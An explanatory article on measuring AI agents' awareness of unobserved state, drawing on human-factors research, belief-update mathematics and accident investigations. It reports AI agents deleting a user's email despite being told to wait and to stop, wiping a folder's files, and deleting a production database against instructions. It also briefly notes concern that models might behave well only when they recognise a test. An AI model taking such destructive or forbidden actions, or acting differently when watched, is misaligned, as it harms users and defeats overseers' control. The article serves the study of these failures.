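# Measuring whether AI agents keep an accurate picture of what they cannot see

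## What unobserved state is and what it means to keep track of it

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of which facts around them matter now, what those facts mean for the task, and what will probably happen next. The term comes from military aviation. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, adopted it in the 1980s and developed ways to measure it in pilots, air traffic controllers and others who cannot see most of what their work involves. AI agents are now in a similar position. An agent that spends hours on a task reads the results of its own commands while files and stock levels change and other people act elsewhere. How well it finishes the task depends partly on whether it keeps an accurate picture of what it cannot see.

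### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's software agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A program around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request and standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

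Nearly everything the model learns about the world after the start comes from those appended outputs. Each output is an observation, and it covers only what the command reported. If a command copies a file and someone edits the original a minute later, the output may confirm the copy but won't show the edit.

Older observations can also drop out of the text. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can use at once. When a long run approaches that limit, the program replaces the history with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary and is told to keep design decisions and unresolved bugs and to discard redundant tool output. Anthropic's engineers warn that aggressive compaction can lose details that turn out to matter only later.

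### Moving a customer database

In an invented example, an agent has to move a company's customer records from an old database to a new one and then delete the old one. The work takes 300 steps, and the agent sees only the output of its own commands. It cannot see five facts that are relevant to the job.

| Fact out of view | What the agent has read | Why that may no longer be enough |
|---|---|---|
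| Whether last night's backup finished | A log line saying that the backup had started | The backup may have failed an hour later |
| Whether all 12 tables copied correctly | The word "done" after each copy | The copy command prints "done" even when it skips rows |
| Whether a colleague has resumed writing to the old database | An early note that the colleague had paused | The colleague can start again without telling the agent |
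| How much disk space is left | One reading, before the copying began | The agent's own copying uses up space |
| Whether an instruction requires sign-off before deletion | The instruction itself, at step 3 | Compaction may have removed it from the text |

These are the agent's unobserved state, meaning facts about its surroundings that bear on its task but are absent from its latest observation. They are unobserved for different reasons, and knowing the reason helps in finding out what went wrong. The agent never learned how the backup ended. It did learn that the colleague had paused, which was true at the time, but if the colleague has since gone back to work, that belief is now stale, meaning that a later change has made it false. The instruction at step 3 has not changed, but by step 290, when deletion comes up, the model's input may contain no trace of it. An administrator with access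 to the backup log, both databases and the full transcript could answer all five questions in a few minutes, and those answers would be the ground truth.

### Partial observability and the belief update

The standard mathematical description of this problem, the partially observable Markov decision process, long predates language models. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into AI. In this model, the world is in some state that the agent never observes directly. When the agent takes an action, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation whose probability depends on the action and the new state. A reward function defines what counts as doing well.

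Their example is a robot in an office building whose corridors look much alike. If it acted only on its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looked the same, so it needs some memory of where it has been. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, apply the scheme to an office agent. The action might update a customer record, and the observation is the reply, which could be the updated record, a success message or an error. The state is the whole digital workspace, perhaps millions of files together with service settings and logs. The agent generally can't read all of it because of its size and access restrictions.

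What the agent can keep is a belief, which in this mathematics means a probability for each possible state. ("Belief" implies nothing about consciousness. It is what the agent takes to be true, as its answers, actions or internal activity show.) After each action and observation, the agent should revise it by a fixed rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b is the old belief, b′ is the new one, a is the action and o is the observation. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability of the observation if the world is now in s′. The first step, prediction, uses T to update the old belief for whatever may have changed in the meantime. The second, correction, multiplies each state's predicted probability by O, the probability of what the agent has just seen if the world is in that state. Dividing by the total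 then makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the only hidden fact in the database case is whether the colleague is writing to the old database, and that at step 100 the agent has good grounds for putting the chance at 10%. Over the next fifty steps, a colleague who isn't writing to it has a 20% chance of starting again. For simplicity, assume that a colleague who has started does not stop. The prediction for step 150 is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28.

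At step 150 the agent counts the rows in one table and finds the same number as before. This result is certain if nobody is writing and has an even chance if the colleague is, since the colleague may be editing existing rows or working in another table. The weights are 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14 for writing and 0.72 × 1 = 0.72 for not writing, so the probability that the colleague is writing falls to 0.14 / 0.86, or about 16%.

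Although the agent has received reassuring news, the belief it should hold has risen from 10% to 16%, because the colleague could have come back during the fifty steps that went by, and one row count is not strong enough evidence to offset that chance. An agent that skipped the prediction step would get 0.05 ÷ 0.95, about 5%, and would be more confident than before. This mistake is easy to make. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) note in *Belief-State Engine* that skipping the step gives a wrong belief whenever the state can change between observations, and they acknowledge that the algorithm in an earlier version of their work left it out.

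Kaelbling and colleagues argue against having an agent remember only the likeliest state, because an agent has to take its own uncertainty into account. A robot that may be lost, for example, should sometimes stop and read the signs. In the database case, the likeliest state is "nobody is writing", but that alone doesn't justify deleting the database. An agent that also remembers the 16% chance that somebody is writing has a reason to run a check, such as listing open connections to the old database, before it does something it cannot undo.

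The example also separates two standards for judging a belief. The first is the ground truth, which is whether the colleague is actually writing. The second is the evidence-supported belief, which is the 16% probability that the agent's observations justify, whatever the colleague is doing. An agent that reports 16% has tracked the state as well as its observations allow, even if the colleague is writing. An agent that says the colleague is definitely not writing may be right, but it is more confident than its evidence justifies.

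Language model agents usually do not carry out this calculation, because they lack inputs such as the probability that a colleague resumes work. Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, point out that neither the dynamics of the environment nor the best way to summarise the past is known in practice, so standard agents work from the history of their actions and observations instead. Any belief about the hidden state stays implicit in the model's processing of that text. When agents do keep separate notes, they tend to leave out the uncertainty. *Belief Memory* (2026) observes that existing memory systems store conclusions from partial evidence as if they were settled fact. For example, an agent records "Table 4 copied" without noting that some rows may have been skipped.

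An agent's full history contains all the evidence it has ever had, so mathematically a separate belief adds nothing. But Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that the model responds to a particular text. Two histories can justify exactly the same belief and still lead to different actions, because one is longer or lists events in another order. The argument from mathematics is even weaker after compaction, because what remains is no longer the full history. The update rule is therefore a poor description of how an agent works and is best used as a standard for judging one. It also follows that an evaluator usually has no stored probability to look up and has to elicit the belief, most obviously by asking the agent.

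### Endsley's definition and its three levels

Human factors researchers studied situation awareness in people by asking them questions. The engineer Mica Endsley formally defined the term in 1988 and published a full model in 1995. By her definition, a person with situation awareness perceives the things that matter in a given space and time, understands what they mean, and can predict their state in the near future. In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe this as the de facto definition across fields and extend it to AI systems as a functional capacity that researchers can measure while leaving aside the question of consciousness.

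The three parts are levels, each built on the one before. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) illustrates them with a door. Perception (Level 1) is knowing that the door is locked. Comprehension (Level 2) is understanding that the lock stands in the way of the current goal, and projection (Level 3) is expecting to need a particular key soon. For the database agent, one question at each level might run:

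- Perception: is anyone writing to the old database at this moment?
- Comprehension: does the new database now hold every record that the old one holds?
- Projection: at the present rate of copying, will the disk fill up before the last table is across?

An agent can succeed at perception and still fail at comprehension. It may have in its text both the colleague's new activity and the fact that the customer table was copied at step 60, yet never conclude that the copy is out of date. Comprehension also depends on the goal in a way that perception does not. If the task were to make a snapshot of the database as it stood at noon, the colleague's writes would hardly matter.

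The standard way to ask people such questions is the freeze probe, in which an experimenter stops a simulation, blanks the displays and asks the operator about the current situation. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record of what was true at that moment.

### Awareness, decision and performance

Endsley treats situation awareness as a state of knowledge and calls the process of reaching that state situation assessment. Endsley also separates situation awareness from the decision that follows it and from the performance of the action that follows the decision. Good awareness makes good decisions more likely but does not guarantee them.

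The database agent can go wrong at any of these points. It may not know that the colleague has resumed writing. It may know and still decide to delete the old database. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports language models that had every relevant fact right and still chose the wrong action. Or the agent may correctly decide to wait, then type a command that deletes the wrong thing. However, an agent with a false belief about the colleague will do no harm if the colleague happens to have gone home.

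For this reason, the outcome of a task is weak evidence of awareness. Critics have long complained that people use the concept circularly, explaining an operator's bad response by a loss of awareness and then citing the bad response as proof of that loss. The complaint is fair against anyone who infers awareness from results alone. It is much weaker when an investigator measures what the operator knew separately, before the result is in, because the measured knowledge may then not match the result.

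### The other "situational awareness"

AI safety research usually uses "situational awareness" in a different sense. *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs*, the workshop paper that introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, defines it as a model's knowledge about itself and its situation, together with the ability to make inferences from that knowledge. One part of the dataset tests whether a model can judge how it can and cannot influence the world. Another tests whether it can tell if a piece of text probably comes from its training, from a test or from real use. The work was motivated by the concern that a model that recognises a test could behave well only while being tested.

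*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) lists five levels of situational awareness in this sense. At the lowest, a system can identify itself as an AI, and at the highest, it can predict its own behaviour. The levels between include knowledge of its training and reasoning about its own future. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues count situational awareness among eight properties that could contribute to humans losing control of AI systems.

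Endsley's concept is about knowledge of the task's surroundings, while the safety concept is about a model's knowledge of itself and its own circumstances. An agent could know exactly which model it is and that someone is testing it, without knowing whether last night's backup finished. The spelling doesn't show which concept is meant, since human factors authors use both "situation" and "situational".

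Some work conflates the two. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Endsley for the part of the benchmark it calls situational awareness, but that part consists of four kinds of question: causal inference from a text, recognition of misuse, planning, and items adapted from the Situational Awareness Dataset, such as whether the model's answer is likely to be used in an evaluation of its capabilities. A model could do well on all four and still, around step 180, lose track of who is writing to the old database.

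## Lapses that led to accidents, in people and in AI agents

Accident investigators try to establish both what was true and what the people involved believed at the time, so their reports are a good guide to the errors that a measure of situation awareness has to detect. In 1995 Endsley published a taxonomy of these errors, arranged by the levels of perception, comprehension and projection.

### Endsley's taxonomy of errors

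Endsley and Rodgers (1997) set out the taxonomy in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, a study of air traffic controllers for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The table lists the causes of error it names, each with an invented example from the database move. A mental model here is someone's understanding of how a system works, which they use to interpret what they see and predict what comes next.

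| Level | Cause of the error | Example in the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The information is not available | The agent has no access to the backup log |
| Perception | The information is hard to detect | A warning about skipped rows sits in the middle of 4,000 lines of output |
| Perception | Nobody monitors or observes it | The agent could list open connections to the old database but never does |
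| Perception | The person misperceives it | The agent reads "11 of 12 tables verified" as meaning all of them |
| Perception | The person forgets it | The agent read at step 3 that deletion needs sign-off, but has lost this by step 290 |
| Comprehension | No good mental model | The agent doesn't know how the copy command works, so it can't tell what "done" covers |
| Comprehension | The wrong mental model | The agent thinks the new database mirrors the old one live, so a colleague's edits seem harmless |
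| Comprehension | Too much reliance on defaults | The agent assumes that the backup finished because backups usually do |
| Projection | No mental model good enough for prediction | The agent knows how much disk space is left, but not that indexing the tables will use more |
| Projection | Over-projection of a current trend | The agent estimates disk use from the small tables, although the largest comes last |

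Several of these errors can leave an agent with the same false belief. It may think that nobody is writing to the old database because it never looked, misread a list of connections, lost an earlier warning, or assumed that a paused colleague would stay paused. Asking the agent about the colleague would expose the false belief in every case, but not its cause. To find the cause, an evaluator also needs to know what information reached the agent, when it arrived, and whether it was still in its context when the agent acted.

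### How often each error occurs in aviation

Endsley reviewed major airline accidents blamed on pilot error and found a lapse of situation awareness in 88% of them. The lapse was in perception in 72% of those cases, comprehension in 22% and projection in 6%. Jones and Endsley (1996) then applied the same three levels to incidents that pilots and controllers had reported to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They classified 76% of the pilots' awareness errors as errors of perception. For 33 incidents involving controllers, the split was 69% perception, 19% comprehension and 12% projection.

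Failures to monitor or observe something made up 51.5% of the controllers' perception errors, most often because another task had distracted the controller. Forgetting accounted for 18.2%, frequently under a high workload, and unavailable information for another 18.2%. The rest involved information that was hard to detect (6.1%) or that the controller misperceived (6.1%). These percentages come from few cases. They are consistent with a total of 48 errors across the 33 incidents (33 in perception, 9 in comprehension and 6 in projection), which would mean six cases of forgetting and two of over-projecting a trend.

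Endsley and Rodgers warn that the controllers' incidents are not a representative sample, since people chose to report them, and that the reports often contain too little detail to show why an error occurred. Controllers also could not report lapses they never noticed. The accident figures have a further weakness because investigators assign causes after the event and often rely on interviews. Someone who knows that two aircraft collided can nearly always find a fact that somebody should have known. Critics of the concept object to a similar circularity, and the 88% figure is open to that objection.

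The share of comprehension errors is also small partly because of how the taxonomy defines them. An error counts as a comprehension error only if the person perceived the information correctly, so the category excludes anyone who missed the information.

Accident counts also don't show how often people lose track without any consequence. In 1993, US en route centres, which control aircraft between airports, recorded 430 operational errors, in which a controller let an aircraft get closer to another aircraft or an obstacle than the rules allow. The centres handled about 37 million aircraft that year, or about 86,000 per error. Errors this rare are hard to observe as they happen, which is partly why Endsley and Rodgers replayed recordings of them to working controllers and questioned the controllers.

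Perception errors are the most common kind in airline accidents, pilots' reports and controllers' reports, and the information that people missed was often in front of them. Rodgers and Nye (1993) reviewed three and a half years of minor and moderate operational errors and found that 47% involved inappropriate use of data on the radar display. A test with only hard questions about meaning and prediction would therefore miss much of what goes wrong for people. None of these percentages is an estimate for AI agents.

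### Forgotten state: a runway and an inbox

On the evening of 1 February 1991, a USAir Boeing 737 landed at Los Angeles and hit a Skywest commuter aircraft that was waiting on the same runway for permission to take off. The collision and fire killed 34 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) included the radio transcript in *Runway Collision of USAir Flight 1493, Boeing 737 and Skywest Flight 5569* (1991), and readers can use it to follow the controller's awareness almost second by second.

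At 18:04:44 the controller told the Skywest crew to taxi onto the runway and hold there. She was also trying to reach another commuter aircraft, which was waiting to cross the runway further along and had left her radio frequency by mistake. When she cleared it to cross at 18:05:16, she mentioned that traffic would hold in position, so she still knew about the Skywest aircraft. At 18:05:53, 37 seconds later, she cleared the USAir flight to land on the same runway. The NTSB concluded that she forgot the Skywest aircraft because she was preoccupied with the one she had lost contact with.

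A second error kept the controller from noticing the first, because it made her mistaken picture of the traffic agree with the evidence at her desk. A third commuter aircraft, the same model as the Skywest one, was moving along a taxiway in front of the tower. Controllers track each flight with a paper slip called a flight progress strip, and a colleague had misfiled the strip for this one. The controller had the Skywest strip, and the aircraft on the taxiway seemed to match it, so she took that aircraft for Skywest.

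When the third aircraft called for take-off at 18:06:08, 15 seconds after the landing clearance, she began searching for its missing strip. The NTSB lists this search among the distractions that led to the accident. It started too late to explain the clearance, and at most it took up time in which she might have noticed the mistake.

The controller forgot one aircraft and misperceived another, which Endsley classes as errors of perception. Her reasoning was sound given her belief that the runway was empty. She was not overwhelmed by the volume of traffic, which she described as light to moderate. Earlier studies found more controller errors under low and moderate workloads than under high ones, though Endsley and Rodgers note that high workloads may be less common. The ground radar display at her position was out of service, but the NTSB thought a working one would probably not have prevented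 the collision. She had no reason to look at that stretch of runway, because she believed the aircraft was somewhere else.

The NTSB blamed the tower's management and the FAA for failing to provide safeguards against lapses like hers, and did not name her lapse as the probable cause. The tower had stopped passing strips through the ground controllers' position to reduce their workload, so the local controller had to rely on her memory and eyesight. Six weeks before the accident, a supervisor watching her work had recorded that she lost awareness of the separation between aircraft and misidentified an aircraft. The supervisor discussed these errors with her but arranged no further training.

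In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described an AI agent that lost an instruction (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). Yue had asked OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on its user's computer, to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by Yue's account the agent lost the original instruction in the process. It began deleting email in bulk, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted.

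If Yue is right, this was a memory failure, because the agent once had the instruction in its text and later did not. A screenshot shows that Yue sent the agent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, first asking what it was doing and then telling it three times to stop. Those messages were new, so compaction could explain how the deletion began but probably not why it continued. The screenshot is consistent with the program not passing the messages to the model while a series of commands was running, which would mean the model lacked the information. It is also consistent with the model reading them and continuing anyway, in which case the failure would be in its decision rather than its awareness.

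According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she also wondered whether she had missed one. The text that the model received after compaction would show whether compaction had removed the request to wait. Without that text, the case rests on Yue's own diagnosis, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

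When an agent breaks an instruction, the violation alone does not show whether the agent had lost the instruction or still had it and acted against it. For example, Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* quotes an Ars Technica report that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to modify code.

The controller and the email agent forgot in different ways. The controller could still recover what she knew. After colleagues relieved her, she went back to the tower, asked them to look for the Skywest flight and told her supervisor that she believed USAir had hit it. A model cannot recall a sentence that compaction has removed from its text, and has to read it again from somewhere else. Half a minute of distraction was enough to make the controller forget, whereas text in a context window stays there until the program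 removes it. An investigator with the full log can find the exact step at which that happened, which nobody could do for the controller. A closer parallel to her lapse would be a model that overlooks an instruction still present in its text.

The two cases are more alike in their lack of a safeguard. In Yue's account, the agent's only restraint was a sentence in the text that compaction rewrote. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code users can require the agent to ask permission before certain actions, but some programmers let it make more decisions on its own, partly to save time. The Los Angeles tower had stopped using strips at ground control for much the same reason.

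### A command mistaken for its effect: a valve and a folder

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, became serious because operators wrongly believed a valve had closed. Pressure had risen in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve had opened to reduce it, as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and the reactor lost coolant through it for more than two hours.

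A light in the control room led the operators to think that the valve was shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported later that year, found that the plant had added this light after the valve stuck open in an incident a year before. But the light showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve, not the valve's position, so it could not reveal that the valve had stuck open again.

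The operators first lacked information about the valve's position, which the taxonomy counts as a perception error even when the design is at fault. They also had the wrong mental model, because they thought the light showed the valve's position. As the leak continued, they did not heed other signs that something was wrong, so they made a comprehension error as well. There was similar confusion over the emergency water supply. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps were running. But a valve was closed on each of the two lines they fed, so no water could reach the steam generators. Two lights showed that the valves were closed, but the operator noticed neither. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

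Other investigations had concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause. The President's Commission disagreed, although it accepted that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling systems on. It pointed to poor training, among other things. The operators had received no specific training about the dangers of boiling conditions in the core, and the simulator they practised on could not at the time reproduce what they faced. The investigators therefore agreed on what the operators did but disagreed about the cause. Any statistic that starts from accidents "associated with pilot error" depends on similar judgements.

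In July 2025 an AI agent made a comparable mistake. *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database records a complaint from Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Gupta had asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. According to a press report in the database, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent began moving files as if the folder existed. Each file apparently took the name meant for the folder and replaced the file before it, so only one was left.

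How to classify this error depends on what the failed command printed. If it printed an error message, the agent overlooked or misread information in its text. If it printed nothing, the information was unavailable and the agent relied on the default assumption that commands to create folders usually work. According to the database's summary, Gupta complained that the agent misinterpreted a failed command. Slashdot quotes Gemini's later explanation that the command had "likely" failed silently. This explanation is weak evidence, because a model asked about its mistake afterwards produces a plausible account from the text it has, which may not describe what it took to be true when it began moving the files. The command's original output would be much better evidence.

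Both the operators and the agent assumed that a command had worked because it had been sent. The agent could probably have checked with a single command to list the folder's contents, while the operators had no direct display of the valve's position and would have had to infer it from other readings. However, the plant kept producing readings whether or not anyone asked for them. A coding agent usually gets no such readings, so if it never runs the check, nothing else is likely to reveal the mistake.

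### What a question would have revealed

A question could have exposed the lapse at Los Angeles only if it was asked at the right time. If someone had asked the controller at 18:05:16 which aircraft were on the runway, she would probably have answered correctly. Had they asked 37 seconds later instead, she would likely have answered wrongly, unless the question prompted her to look again. That reminder might have prevented the accident, but it would also have spoiled the measurement of what she remembered.

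If the operators at Three Mile Island had been asked whether the valve was closed, they would presumably have said yes, and been wrong. Asking how they knew would have revealed that they were relying on the light, and then that their mental model was faulty. Gemini CLI could have been asked the same two questions about the new folder. For Yue's agent, the useful question after compaction would have been whether it needed approval to delete anything. A "no" would have supported Yue's explanation. If the agent had said "yes" and kept deleting, that would have shown that it still knew the instruction but wasn't following it.

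## How the freeze-and-ask method works with people

In a freeze probe, researchers hide the displays before asking questions, so the operator cannot look up the answers. Endsley devised the best-known form, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in the late 1980s, at first for fighter pilots, and researchers have since adapted it for air traffic control, nuclear control rooms and medicine. SAGAT has more supporting evidence than any other measure of situation awareness, and it also receives most of the criticism.

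### The SAGAT procedure

Endsley gives detailed instructions in a paper in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), conference proceedings that she edited with Daniel Garland. Experts first analyse the job to work out what an operator needs to know at each of the three levels, and the experimenters turn the results into a pool of questions. Participants then practise, usually over three to five freezes. The experimenter tells them to work as they normally would and to treat the questions as secondary.

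During the test, the simulation stops without warning and every display goes blank. Endsley's rule of thumb is to give participants three to five minutes to build up a picture before the first freeze, and to leave at least a minute between freezes. Within those limits, the timing should be random, because earlier studies showed that participants can work out and prepare for freezes that coincide with particular events or always come at the same point. A drawback of random timing is that many freezes happen when little is going on. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers to each question were enough for each design being compared.

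A computer then asks participants a random selection of questions from the pool. Participants who are unsure should guess, and there is no penalty for a wrong answer, since people also rely on expectations from experience when they make real decisions. Participants should answer even the questions that seem unimportant, because a pilot who has missed an approaching aircraft, for example, does not know that its position matters. If the experimenter asked only about urgent matters, the pilot could learn from the questions where to look when the simulation resumed. Repeated questions on a single topic cause a related problem, because participants shift their attention to that topic and score higher on it, although they may know less about everything else.

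The freeze ends after a fixed time, even if the participant hasn't answered every question. The displays come back and the task continues from where it stopped. Neither two-minute freezes nor three freezes in a 15-minute trial have caused obvious difficulty.

The simulator records the true values at the moment of each freeze. If a question is about meaning and a computer can't answer it, an expert observer with access to all the information supplies the answer. The experimenter marks a response correct if it falls within a tolerance that suits the job, such as 10 miles per hour for an aircraft's speed, and marks a blank as wrong. If several people are working in the same simulation, they all answer at the same time and may not confer.

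This scoring compares answers with the ground truth rather than with what the available evidence supported, so a wrong answer could mean either that the operator overlooked the information or that they never had it. An evidence-based standard would be close to what Richard Pew, at the same conference, called attainable awareness, the best that anyone could manage with the information available.

### Controllers watching recorded errors

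Endsley and Rodgers replayed recordings of operational errors to controllers and froze the playback. A system called SATORI rebuilt the radar picture from a control centre's computer tapes and synchronised it with the radio traffic. Twenty controllers from the Atlanta en route centre took part, all qualified on the airspace they were watching. The experiment covered 14 errors, and four controllers watched each one.

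Each re-creation ran for the ten minutes leading up to an error. The screen went blank two minutes before the error and again at the moment it happened. At each freeze, the controllers received a map of the sector showing its airways and boundaries but no aircraft. They marked where they thought each aircraft was and answered questions about details such as its altitude, its speed and whether it had completed its latest clearance (a controller's instruction or permission to fly a certain way). They also said which pairs of aircraft had come too close together, or would on their present courses. On average, 12.9 aircraft were present.

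| What the controllers had to report | Correct | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| That the aircraft was there | 67.1% | All aircraft present |
| Whether it was climbing, descending or level | 66.4% | Aircraft reported |
| Altitude, within 300 feet | 59.7% | Aircraft reported |
| Heading, within 15 degrees | 48.4% | Aircraft reported |
| The number in its call sign | 38.4% | Aircraft reported |
| Whether it was turning | 35.1% | Aircraft reported |
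| Speed, within 10 knots | 28.0% | Aircraft reported |
| Pairs with a separation problem | 86.2% | All such pairs |
| Aircraft about to leave the sector | 63.5% | All such aircraft |
| Aircraft with an unfinished clearance | 23.2% | All such aircraft |

Controllers reported only about two-thirds of the aircraft on the screen, and they knew the altitude of 59.7% of those. They therefore knew the altitude of roughly 40% of all the aircraft, and the speed of fewer than 20%.

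Controllers recalled a smaller share of the aircraft as traffic increased, with a steep decline beyond eight to ten aircraft. The number of aircraft accounted for about a third of the variation in that share. Controllers also knew less about the aircraft they did report, including their positions, altitudes, speeds and headings. Heavier traffic did not significantly affect their accuracy about separation problems or a few other questions, such as whether an aircraft was turning or following its clearance. Endsley and Rodgers interpreted the steady separation scores to mean that busy controllers let other details go so they could keep track of separation, which matters most. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, and it nearly always works. It would also explain the very low score for unfinished clearances, since a controller who has given an instruction moves on to the next problem.

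That reading is plausible, but the scoring was biased towards it. Endsley and Rodgers did not count false alarms, meaning pairs that a controller listed although they had no separation problem. A controller who listed every pair on the screen would have scored 100%. If controllers became less certain in heavy traffic and listed more pairs to be safe, their scores would have stayed high even as their awareness declined.

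The 86.2% is also hard to reconcile with what the controllers reported about the two aircraft in each error. In ten of the 14 scenarios, none of the four viewers named the pair two minutes beforehand, perhaps because the original controller had sometimes not yet given the faulty instruction and there was nothing to see. At the moment of the error, at least one viewer missed the error in eight scenarios. In three of these, the viewers had put both aircraft on the map but had not seen that they were too close. In the other five, at least one of the aircraft was missing from a viewer's map. Asking only about separation would have produced the same wrong answer in all eight, although a controller who has not noticed an aircraft needs different help from one who has misjudged where it is going.

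Scores at the two freezes did not differ significantly. The controllers rated their workload clearly higher at the second freeze, but Endsley and Rodgers could not tell whether a heavy workload had led to the error or seeing an error had made the work seem heavier. The similar scores may mean that gaps in awareness already existed at the first freeze, two minutes earlier, or that the experiment was too small to detect a change. Another weakness is that every re-creation froze at about eight and ten minutes, so a controller might have expected the freezes by the third one. Endsley's own instructions are meant to prevent this.

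The largest limitation is that the controllers only watched traffic, without having given the instructions or being able to change anything. Endsley and Rodgers cite a study by Mogford and Tansley (1991), who used a similar procedure with trainees actively controlling simulated traffic. The trainees reported 86% of positions correctly, 82% of headings, 73% of altitudes, 55% of call signs and 53% of speeds. They did better than the experienced Atlanta controllers on every item, which suggests that people keep track of a situation better when they are acting in it. However, the two groups saw different traffic, and the Atlanta recordings were unusually busy, with about 50% more aircraft than the centre's average of 8.4. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what working controllers know. The ranking of the items is more trustworthy, since speed came last in both studies.

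### Questions without a freeze, and self-ratings

A freeze requires a simulator, or at least a recording. Where neither is available, experimenters can ask the operator questions during the work. These real-time probes can be part of the scenario, as when a colleague who is in on the experiment asks for an update. The experimenters record whether the answer was right and often how long it took.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso and colleagues developed for air traffic control in the 1990s, is a stricter form of the same idea. *Situation Awareness Measurement*, a review by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues of 17 measures for military command systems, describes the procedure. A telephone rings at the controller's position. The controller picks it up when ready, and the caller asks a question such as which of two aircraft is higher. The displays stay on, so the controller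 can look for the answer. Response time on correct answers measures awareness, and the time taken to pick up the telephone measures workload.

SAGAT and SPAM differ in what counts as knowing something. Under SAGAT, a controller knows an aircraft's altitude only if they can state it with the screen off. Under SPAM, a controller who finds the altitude at a glance has good awareness, because knowing where to look is part of the skill. A slow answer suggests that the controller had to search.

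The easiest method is to ask people to rate themselves. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants finish the task and then score it from 1 to 7 on ten scales: familiarity of the situation, focusing of attention, quantity of information, quality of information, instability, concentration of attention, complexity, variability, arousal and spare mental capacity. A shorter version covers demands on attention, supply of attention, and understanding. SART takes a few minutes with pen and paper, needs no simulator and works in any field.

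SART's main weakness is that none of its ten scales concerns a particular fact. Operators who are confidently wrong can't know that they should give themselves a low score. Salmon and colleagues add that people forget the periods when they were lost, and that those who did well on the task tend to assume their awareness was good. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that SART scores usually don't correlate significantly with SAGAT scores, but do rise and fall with workload and confidence.

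One result they cite is a particular problem for SART. It comes from a study using QUASA, a technique in which participants answer true-or-false questions about the situation and rate their confidence in each answer. People with higher SART scores were more confident in their answers but got fewer of them right. A single study can't settle the matter, but this one fits the other evidence that self-ratings measure how sure people feel.

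### Comparing the measures

In a meta-analysis of 243 studies, Endsley (2021) compared the methods that use direct questions. Her main test was sensitivity, meaning how often each method detected a difference in awareness when there was reason to expect one, for instance between experts and novices or between two displays. SAGAT detected the difference in 94% of studies, real-time probes in 73% and SPAM in 64%. SAGAT and SPAM predicted people's performance equally well.

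Moens and colleagues report that the figure was 85.5% across all 152 SAGAT studies. It rose to 94% when Endsley kept only the 64 that had used the technique as she intended, with freezes during the scenario, separate analysis of each question or level, and enough participants. Excluding misuse is reasonable in principle, since a study that asks its questions only at the end of a trial is hardly using SAGAT. But Endsley invented the method, and she was deciding which studies had used it properly. If the 64% for SPAM was not filtered in a similar way, it is fairer to compare it with 85.5%, which still puts SAGAT ahead, but by about 21 percentage points instead of 30.

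Sensitivity is also an imperfect test of a measure. It assumes the expected difference is real, so a method that correctly found no benefit from a new display would score lower. Studies that find a difference are probably easier to publish too, which would inflate all the sensitivity figures.

Moens and colleagues identified 38 tools for measuring situation awareness and concluded that SAGAT may currently be the best practice. They draw on more than 477 primary studies, but for SAGAT's validity across different fields they rely largely on two meta-analyses, both written by Endsley. Their review is therefore not an independent test of her results, though it shows that nothing in the wider literature has overturned them.

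There is less evidence on reliability. Salmon and colleagues cite a study in which four fighter pilots took part in two sets of simulated missions and had nearly the same average scores each time, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. A study of nursing students in the meta-review measured how well the questions agreed with one another and found much lower figures, from 0.37 to 0.72. Repeating the test shows whether a person's score is stable, whereas agreement between questions shows whether someone who gets one right tends to get the others right. A controller who knows an aircraft's altitude may not know that its clearance is unfinished, and the Atlanta results suggest that controllers can know one without the other. Low agreement is therefore a reason to report answers question by question and to be wary of a single overall score.

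### Memory and interruption

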